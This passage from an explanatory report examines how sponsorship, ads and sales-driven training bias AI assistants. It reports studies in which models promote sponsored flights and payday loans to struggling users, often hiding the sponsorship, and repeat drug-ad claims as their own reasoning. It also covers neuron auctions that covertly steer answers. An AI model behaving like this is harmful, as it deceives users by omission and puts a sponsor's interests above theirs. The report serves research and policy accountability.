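Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of money in a further experiment by telling the models how much the customer had and what commission the website would earn. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

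log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / customer's money + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight to the probability that it doesn't. α is the model's general tendency to recommend that flight, β is its sensitivity to the customer's loss, and γ is its sensitivity to the website's gain. Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the alternative costs $600. The extra $750 is half of a customer's money if they have $1,500, but 1 percent if they have $75,000. The website earns $13.50 from the sponsored flight at a 1 percent commission and $270 at 20 percent.

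Most models responded more strongly and consistently to the customer's loss than to the commission. On a comparable scale, Gemini 3 Pro's response to the customer's loss (β) was 2.57 and its response to the commission (γ) was 0.01. The models seem to have followed an instruction to promote someone without calculating what the promotion was worth.

Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsored one 21 percent of the time on average. When the customer could afford neither flight, the average rose to 32 percent.

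### Interrupting a purchase

In the next experiment, the customer had decided to book the cheaper flight, which was with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. A helpful assistant would have booked it. The table shows how often five of the models, when they reasoned before replying, brought up the sponsored flight instead. The other columns cover only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, and the ranges show the difference between richer and poorer customers.

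| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favorably | Left out its price | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93–97% | 0% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93–94% | 18–43% | 0–1% | 81–84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 3–34% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–69% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 31–55% | 55–77% | 0–29% | 61–76% |

(For Claude 4.5 Opus, the paper's text gives lower rates of interruption, 28 and 50 percent.)

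The researchers found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops, but omissions were more of a problem. Across all the models, replies that mentioned the sponsored flight omitted its price 21 percent of the time, mostly because of older models, and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time. The system prompt did not tell the models whether to disclose the sponsorship.

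The models rank differently depending on the measure. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed the sponsored flight hardest but was the most open about the sponsorship, while Claude 4.5 Opus never talked the flight up and never disclosed why it had mentioned the flight. Both would have passed if a company had tested only for false statements.

### Homework help and payday loans

Wu and colleagues also tried a more cautious instruction, which told models to promote a sponsor only when they believed it was "necessary for the user's benefit". In one test, a user asked for help with a math problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model tried to solve the problem, so none withheld help to create business for the sponsor. Claude 4.5 Opus still mentioned a sponsor in 25 percent of its replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47 percent, while GPT-5.1 never did.

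In the other test, the user was short of money and the sponsors were two payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans that can trap borrowers in debt. One user couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother, and another had just gambled away their life savings. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders at least 60 percent of the time, and some suggested them every time. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in at most 1 percent of replies.

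GPT-5.1 ignored sponsors when it could solve the problem itself but recommended lenders to people in financial trouble. Perhaps it treated a math student as needing nothing more and someone short of rent as needing money. If so, the condition about the user's benefit may have made the loan look more appropriate. Claude's result shows that a model with the same instruction can still leave the lenders out.

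Payday lending is legal in many places, so these recommendations don't necessarily break a rule. But of the three tests, this one is most like the diabetes pill case, because payday loans appeal most to the people they are most likely to hurt.

### Repeating the flight test

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these experiments in May 2026 on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Wu and colleagues had already tested the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials, ranging from 17 to 81 percent by model. All ten recommended it more often to customers who seemed richer.

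The researchers first got very different numbers, because they had written their software from the original paper's description and it left out some details. Like Wu and colleagues, they used another model as a "judge" to read and label replies. Three faults followed:

- The judge had a limit of 64 tokens, or word fragments. Some judges spent all of them on hidden reasoning and returned no label, so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7 percent when it should have been around 65.
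- Some models' answers arrived in a data field meant for their reasoning. The software looked in the usual field and stored an empty reply.
- The judge could read the answering model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the prompt. It concluded that the model had told the customer about the sponsorship, so the rate of concealment appeared to be 3 percent instead of about 96.

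Any of these faults could have made the results look reassuring. Even after the researchers fixed them, the measured rate depended heavily on the judge. On the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate was 47 percent with GPT-4o as the judge, 65 percent with an open-weight model and 71 percent with GPT-4o mini. Comparisons made with a single judge are therefore more reliable than any one percentage.

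The replication supports the original findings less evenly than its summary suggests. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo interrupted purchases 73 to 86 percent of the time, but in the replication it did so only 11 percent of the time. The replication also presents its α for this model, 0.81, as a close match for the original 0.86, but the two values seem to be on different scales. The original values look like probabilities, because Claude 4.5 Opus has an α of 0 and almost never chose the sponsored flight. A log-odds of 0 would mean choosing it half the time. The new value is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69 percent, so the comparison is between 69 and 86 percent.

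The finding about commissions held up better. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's sponsored rate by no more than 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's money from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

The two OpenAI models promoted a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The software counted a reply as a promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a warning against such loans. The researchers checked 30 random replies and put such errors below 2 percent, but a sample of 30 with no errors is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. Even at that rate, the great majority of replies would have been promotions.

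### What a customer can do

The researchers then tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
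| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table worked best, and the result hardly depended on the judge. But that prompt also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked almost as well for the open-weight models. The table may have helped GPT-4o, whose rate was 13 percent with the price instruction alone and zero with both. To measure how much a table helps, the researchers would have to ask for one without mentioning price.

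The customer's instruction to "pick the cheapest" lowered GPT-4o's sponsored rate more than the website's system prompt instruction to serve only the customer, which lowered it from 45 to 26 percent. One reason may be that "pick the cheapest" is a precise rule, while a model can interpret "best interests" in many ways.

This defense works only if the customer suspects a problem and the model has the full list of flights. If a website gave its assistant only sponsored flights, even a neutral table would contain only those. The defense would also do little for someone in urgent need of cash, who may not know which alternatives to compare.

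Customers may also fail to notice that they need protection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had randomly made a fifth of the books sponsored, without telling participants. Persuasion by the assistants nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Recommendations like those in the flight test can therefore change what people pick.

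### A drug ad before a medical question

A model can also favor an advertiser without being told to. In November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published "Ad-verse Effects", a study of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in The Lancet Digital Health. Shryock (2026) describes the design in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. Physicians wrote 33 clinical cases, and the models chose a treatment for each. In some trials, a real drug ad, clearly labeled as an ad, came immediately before the case, with everything else unchanged.

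The models chose the advertised drug in 35 percent of responses without the ad and 47.6 percent with it. The drug's merits are unlikely to explain the increase, because the researchers compared each case with and without the ad. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because they collected 258,559 responses.

*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, breaks down the results by company. The increase was more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a treatment for heart failure.

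The ads mostly shifted the models' recommendations among medically acceptable treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The ads seem to have influenced the models most where the medical evidence gave little reason to prefer one option. This makes the effect less dangerous for patients but harder to detect, because a doctor who reviewed the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

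Only 29.9 percent of the models' free-text answers mentioned the ad. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7 percent of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4 percent for other answers. A reader might mistake those claims for the model's own medical reasoning.

The study used one ad and one question per conversation, and it didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's prescription. It tested ads for real medicines, so it doesn't show how the models would respond to an ad for a fake diabetes cure, though the result for unproven supplements is mildly encouraging.

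### Training a model on what sells

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested giving models an objective through training, using two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

For each product, a model wrote two pitches, reasoning privately before each. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty customers, each with a different character description, and wrote each customer's thoughts on the two pitches and choice between them. The researchers kept only the pitch that most customers preferred and trained the model to make it more likely. They repeated this for 1,024 products and tested the trained model on 1,024 new ones. In the other two jobs, simulated voters and social media users replaced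 the customers.

In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the customers had thought. Training minimized this quantity, where P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text:

loss = −log P(winning pitch) − sum of log P(each customer's thoughts)

Neither term depends on whether the pitch is true, so false claims will become more common if they win even slightly more often than honest ones. Suppose 2 percent of pitches contain a false claim and win 60 percent of their contests against honest pitches. About 2.4 percent of the winning pitches will then contain a false claim. The model trains on the winners, so its next pitches should contain more false claims, even though no customer wanted to be deceived.

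The trained models won more often, though the gain was negligible for Qwen's sales pitches. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the texts for several problems. The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem before and after the second kind of training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
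| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which wasn't in the product description. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. The tenth rate, for disinformation in Llama's posts, fell by more than a quarter. Competition for an audience therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, and El and Zou don't explain why this rate fell.

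The paper's summary gives the changes as relative increases, which makes them look larger. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation from Qwen amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. The evidence on sales pitches is even weaker, because if each model wrote one pitch per test product, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The summary also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from versions of Llama trained in different ways.

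The models might have learned tricks that work only on GPT-4o mini, which simulated the audience. To check, El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly its success rate with the simulated customers. This supports using the simulation as a guide to what sells, at least for this model and task.

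The experiment provides weaker evidence about what caused the extra falsehoods, because its main results compare the trained models with the original ones. Some of the change might come from the additional training itself rather than the audience's preferences. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would separate the two effects. The models were also much smaller than those behind the leading assistants.

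### How close the tests come to real products

The four studies resemble different products, and keeping ads out of the model's view would prevent only some of their effects.

| Study | What influenced the model | Closest real product | Would hiding ads from the model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues; *Just Ask for a Table* | An instruction to favor sponsors | A shop or booking site's own assistant | Yes, if the instruction goes too |
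| "Ad-verse Effects" | The text of an ad | An assistant that can read the ads shown to its users | Yes |
| El and Zou | Training on what an audience prefers | An ad-writing tool trained on clicks | No |

The flight test is realistic for a website that licenses a model and writes its own system prompt. Wu and colleagues argue that such websites, as well as the models' developers, should be accountable for what their assistants recommend. The test is much less informative about ChatGPT. If its ads are as separate from its answers as OpenAI says, neither the sponsor instruction nor the drug ad would reach the model. In that case, the two studies show what could go wrong without that separation.

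But the separation has to cover everything the model reads. An assistant that searches the web may find a seller's promotional page, and a user may paste an ad into the chat to ask whether it's genuine. The drug study suggests that such text could influence the answer, though an ad that a user asks about may have a different effect from one that appears before the question.

Commercial influence can also enter a model before anyone shows it an ad. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five models strongly favored well-known drug brands over products with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, their choices substantially raised the cost of medicines. The models may have learned this preference from text in which famous brands appear more often. An assistant with no ads in its prompts could therefore still favor companies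 that advertise heavily elsewhere.

The training route has a closer parallel in Meta's AdLlama, which learned from a model that predicts which wording attracts clicks. Its reward is based on clicks from real people rather than the choices of simulated customers, but neither reward measures whether the text is true. Unlike in El and Zou's experiment, advertisers can reject AdLlama's suggestions and Meta's filters can block them.

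A general assistant could develop a commercial bias in the same way without being shown an ad. If its developer rewarded conversations that led to purchases, training would favor whatever answers came before those purchases, much as the GPT-4o update favored answers that users liked. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this. To measure the effect directly, researchers would need two copies of the model, one trained with the commercial reward and one without. Usually only the developer could provide them.

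## Measures to make all components follow one policy

Remedies for these contradictions are meant to achieve value-consistency, which means that all components of a product follow the same stated policy. Companies control most of these remedies. For example, only a developer can easily compare two versions of its own model. Governments can require some remedies, but a company still has to build them into its ranking, advertising and launch decisions.

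### A cap instead of a penalty

Ranking systems and ad auctions often treat a likely violation as a cost and subtract it from an item's score. Suppose item A is worth 10 points in predicted engagement and has a 30 percent chance of breaking a rule, while item B is worth 6 points and has a 1 percent chance. With a penalty weight of 20, the scores are

A: 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4

B: 6 − 20 × 0.01 = 5.8

B wins. But if A's value rises to 30, A scores 24 and wins easily, although it is just as likely to break the rule as before. The company could make B win again by raising the weight to 83, but if A's value were 60, the weight would have to be more than 186.

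A hard constraint avoids this problem. The system first excludes every item whose violation probability is above a cap, then ranks the rest by value. With a cap of 0.1, A can't appear, whether it is worth 10 points or 10,000. By contrast, a suspected scammer can still buy the slot under Meta's penalty bids by bidding enough. Meta's 95 percent threshold for bans is a very loose cap.

A tight cap excludes many permitted posts when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose users upload a million posts, 1 percent of which break a rule, and the classifier scores 90 percent of the violating posts and 2 percent of the permitted ones above the cap. The platform then excludes 9,000 violations and 19,800 permitted posts, some of the latter perhaps from diabetes clinics. The other 1,000 violations fall below the cap and are ranked on engagement alone, so a company would probably want to keep a penalty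 for items that the cap lets through.

Under the enforcement threshold formula, a 10 percent cap makes sense if showing a violation does nine times as much harm as wrongly excluding a permitted item. That ratio is hard to defend if exclusion means deleting the post, but easier if the platform only stops recommending it, as YouTube did with borderline videos, because the author's followers can still find it.

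### One classifier for every surface

A cap protects users only on the surfaces that apply it. A company could therefore run posts, ads, search suggestions and chat answers through the same violation model and make every surface act on the result. With one model and one threshold, Meta would probably have treated AI Forensics' pornographic images the same way whether they were uploaded as ads or as posts.

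A shared model doesn't help if the surfaces have different rules. In Reuters articles hosted by the Pulitzer Prizes, Jeff Horwitz describes an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed a chatbot to tell someone that advanced colon cancer "is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals", because no policy required the information to be accurate. A classifier enforcing these standards would have approved that answer, even though Meta's advertising rules prohibited dubious health products.

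An internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said this was an error that contradicted the company's policies, and Meta deleted the passage after Reuters asked about it in August 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, so a company also needs to check its internal instructions against its published rules.

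Engineers would have to calibrate a shared model separately for each surface. Suppose the phrase "doctors hate this cure" is nine times as common in violating items as in permitted ones. If 1 percent of posts and 10 percent of ads break the rule, a post with that phrase has about an 8 percent chance of being a violation, and an ad has a 50 percent chance. A scammer's disguise that evades a shared model will also work on every surface.

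### When surfaces should differ

Even a well-calibrated model shouldn't necessarily have the same threshold on every surface, because mistakes do more harm on some surfaces than on others. If a platform wrongly deletes a post, the author can't reach anyone with it, whereas users can still type a search that the platform wrongly withheld as a suggestion. The table applies the threshold formula to invented values for these harms.

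| Surface | Cost of a wrongful block | Cost of a missed violation | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post shown to friends | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Ad | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Post recommended to strangers | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Search suggestion | 1 | 9 | 10% |

These thresholds are all consistent with one policy. The ad threshold is lower than the one for friends' posts because a scam ad can reach many strangers and cost them money. AI Forensics found the opposite pattern at Meta. The audience or the likely harm could justify some difference in thresholds, but extra revenue from advertisers would not.

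How the policy applies should also depend on context. A search engine should be able to show a news article about nudify apps even if the company bans ads for them, and a chatbot may need to repeat a pill seller's claim to explain why it is false. A filter that blocked the same words everywhere would prevent both.

Strict consistency can also make a wrongful block much worse. If each surface has its own classifier, a small shop that loses its ads by mistake may keep its posts and search listing. With a shared classifier, the shop could lose all three at once and earn nothing while it waits for an appeal. A company that shares decisions between surfaces therefore needs a fast way to correct them on every surface.

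### Checking advertisers' identities

After a classifier blocks an ad, the advertiser can return under another name. Identity checks make this harder. According to a 2022 Meta analysis described by Reuters, seven in ten newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or poor-quality products. Stone replied that Meta regularly shuts down such accounts, some on the day they open.

The most detailed evidence on mandatory checks comes from Taiwan. Before the island required platforms to verify all advertisers, about 18 percent of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of Meta's rules against false advertising or banned products. According to one internal analysis, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that compares total amounts, verified advertisers still produced a third of the problematic advertising.

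Taiwan's government credits its stricter rules with a 96 percent fall in investment scam ads and a 94 percent fall in ads that impersonate people. Meta's tests showed a drop of at most 29 percent, but the government's figures cover specific types of scam over about a year and include the effects of fines, automated scanning and a public reporting portal. Meta's figure is probably closer to what verification can achieve alone, at least at first.

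Because of these verification rules, Meta's system wouldn't let Horwitz choose Taiwan or Singapore as a market when placing the banned investment ads. This one attempt doesn't show how well verification stops professional scammers.

Singapore is expanding its requirements. Chee (2026) reports in *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code* that by January 31, 2027, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must check advertisers against government-issued records. They must also block ads from financial firms that aren't licensed in Singapore and look for links that hide their real destination. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to 1 million Singapore dollars.

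Singapore's police said that scam cases on online services fell by 37 percent in 2025, after two earlier codes took effect in June 2024. This is only weak evidence that checking advertisers reduces scams, because those codes covered messaging and online shopping and the figure has no comparison group. The police also said that scammers were adapting to the new safeguards.

Verification has a cost for each advertiser as well as for the platform. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 each. That is trivial for a bank but a lot for someone who spends $50 to advertise homemade cakes, if the platform passes on the cost. Meta's managers also worried about losing income from "Verified for Business", a subscription that costs up to $349.99 a month. (Stone said Meta rejected the outside company because its checks took too long.)

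Determined scammers can sometimes pass identity checks. Meta's consultants found that advertisers in China could use AI tools to make false identity documents, and that fake or stolen accounts were widespread. When a platform verifies advertisers in one country, some scam ads also move to others, as Meta found in Taiwan. Platforms therefore still have to examine what verified advertisers are selling, and verification works best if it applies worldwide.

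### Ads in AI assistants

An AI company can keep ads out of the model's input, as OpenAI says it does, and place them below the finished answer. Some researchers have instead proposed selling influence over the answer itself. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by changing the model's internal calculations without changing the prompt.

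The system uses fill-in-the-blank prompts to find the artificial neurons that most increase the probability of a brand's name. It then offers each advertiser a menu of prices for amplifying different numbers of those neurons. Amplifying more of them makes the assistant recommend the brand more strongly. The system sets its prices to maximize

revenue + w × quality of the answer

The weight w puts a dollar cost on lower quality, so this is another penalty. If w is 10, the platform gains by accepting an extra $3 for an answer that is 0.2 points worse, because the quality loss counts for only $2. Yun and colleagues report that their method preserves writing quality and earns more than standard auctions. But the method would break a promise that ads don't influence answers, and an auditor who read only the prompt would not see that influence.

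Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, propose an auction that excludes some ads before they can affect the answer. Their system builds an answer in segments and, in one version, bases each segment on either an ad or ordinary material, such as a Wikipedia page. To compete, an advertiser must bid at least a reserve price:

reserve price = value of the ordinary material / relevance of the ad

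Better ordinary material therefore makes it harder for any ad to appear. In the invented auction below, for a question about diabetes, the ordinary material is worth $0.30.

| Ad | Relevance | Reserve price | Bid per click | Can compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose meter | 0.30 | $1.00 | $2.00 | Yes |
| Phone contract | 0.05 | $6.00 | $4.00 | No |
| Fake diabetes cure | 0.40 | $0.75 | $3.00 | Yes |

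Among the remaining sources, ads with greater relevance or higher bids are more likely to be selected. A separate setting limits how far bids can move the answer away from the most relevant material. Han and Dai prove that advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. In their experiments, the auction scored higher than an earlier design on both revenue per ad and similarity to ad-free answers.

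The reserve price would keep out many irrelevant ads, but the phone company could still meet it by bidding $6. The fake cure has the lowest reserve price because it is the most relevant to the question, and the formula doesn't measure whether its claims are true. To follow a stated policy, the system would have to exclude ads that likely violate it before calculating any reserve prices.

Strict limits on advertising also have drawbacks for users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026. In the paper's economic model, a moderate cap on the amount of advertising can be better for users overall than either unlimited ads or a ban, because some ad revenue pays for better service. The model assumes a single platform with no competitors. It also doesn't distinguish between permitted and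 prohibited ads, so it doesn't justify accepting ads for fake cures.

### Safety tests before a launch

A company can undo any of these measures with its next update. To guard against this, it can test safety separately from engagement or revenue. It then rejects any change that fails the safety test, however many clicks the change brings, and compares engagement or revenue only among changes that pass. OpenAI promised something similar after the GPT-4o update. Meta's revenue guardrail, as its team manager described it, did the reverse by requiring safety measures to meet a revenue condition.

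The evidence for strict launch rules is mainly what went wrong under weaker ones, and there is little public evidence on how well strict rules work. Strict rules are also hard to apply to rare violations. If 0.17 percent of views go to violating posts and a new ranking formula raises that share by 5 percent, to about 0.18 percent, a company would need about 3.7 million correctly labeled views for each formula, old and new, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance. Reviewers could reduce the work by concentrating on posts flagged by software as suspicious, but they would then miss some disguised violations.

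If a change can launch unless a test shows harm, a team can pass by running a test too small to detect it. A stricter rule would require evidence that any increase in violations is below a set margin. The margin can't be zero, because random variation would make violations appear to rise in about half of all tests of harmless changes. To stop small increases from adding up, the company could compare every new version with the same baseline for a year.

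Strict rules can also block improvements. A new filter might halve scam ads but fail a test for wrongful blocks because it stops a few more honest sellers. The company may then need an exception, and someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch should approve it.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Outsiders can't see whether a company follows its own launch rules, so some governments require inspections. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, now including ChatGPT, to undergo independent audits every year. They must also assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal products.

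*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It covers how auditors checked users' control over recommendations and the bans on targeting ads by profiling minors or using sensitive personal data. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing staff and checking that a control worked at a particular moment. These methods suit an accounting system better than a ranker that keeps learning from new data.

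When checking the rule on minors, Meta's auditors accepted a user's stated age as reasonably certain, so the check would miss a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20. YouTube's auditors said they had confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that the company could tell minors from adults, but published no error rate. The Facebook and Instagram reports had nearly identical methods and conclusions, although the two services have different users.

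TikTok's auditors were more open about the limits of their work, saying they "could not obtain sufficient evidence" to assess all the changes to its recommender during the audit period. TikTok received a negative conclusion on that point, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. This difference could discourage auditors from admitting what they don't know, especially if they depend on the platforms for business.

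Solarova and colleagues recommend tests with simulated users, like those that outside researchers run. The team could read only the public versions of the audit reports, so the auditors may have done more technical work than the published text describes. Later audits may also be better.

Auditors could test value-consistency more thoroughly than outside researchers can. They could submit the same new image as a post, an ad and a chatbot request in a closed copy of the platform, then compare the scores, thresholds and final decisions. This could show which component had failed, and it would avoid the ethical problem of running prohibited ads because no ordinary user would see the image.

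### Fines and action plans

The European Commission can fine companies that break the Digital Services Act. It fined X €120 million in 2025 and the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million in 2026. On July 20, 2026, it fined AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, a record €550 million for doing too little about unsafe and counterfeit products, according to *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that "scale is not an excuse". AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in safety.

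Temu also has to make changes under a plan the Commission accepted in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu will examine whether its recommender systems increase the spread of illegal goods, look at how sellers use its promotional features, and measure whether its safeguards work. This is close to a test of value-consistency, though Temu will carry out the assessment itself. In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* announced a further preliminary finding, that Temu had not done enough to reduce the risk of illegal products.

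On December 3, 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta, too, had broken the Digital Services Act, by doing too little to stop scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports millions of deceptive ads with billions of views in the EU. The Commission found that the risk had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments. It also criticized Meta's fake-account detection and scam-reporting tools, and named advertiser verification as one possible remedy.

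Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to an Associated Press report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The company can still inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The investigation opened in April 2024, more than two and a half years ago, so Meta's systems may have changed.

The maximum fine is 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $9.9 billion for Meta based on its 2024 revenue. That is more than the $7 billion a year Meta was earning worldwide from higher-risk scam ads. But a fine the size of AliExpress's, about $629 million, would equal only 33 days of that income. Past fines therefore give Meta little financial reason to change unless it expects a much larger fine or repeated ones.

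Making platforms pay for users' losses could have a stronger effect. According to Reuters, Meta's staff calculated that possible European and British rules of this kind could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. A platform that had to compensate victims would count their losses among its own costs, so under the threshold formula it would do best to ban suspected scammers on weaker evidence. It would also have more reason to turn away honest sellers who looked risky.
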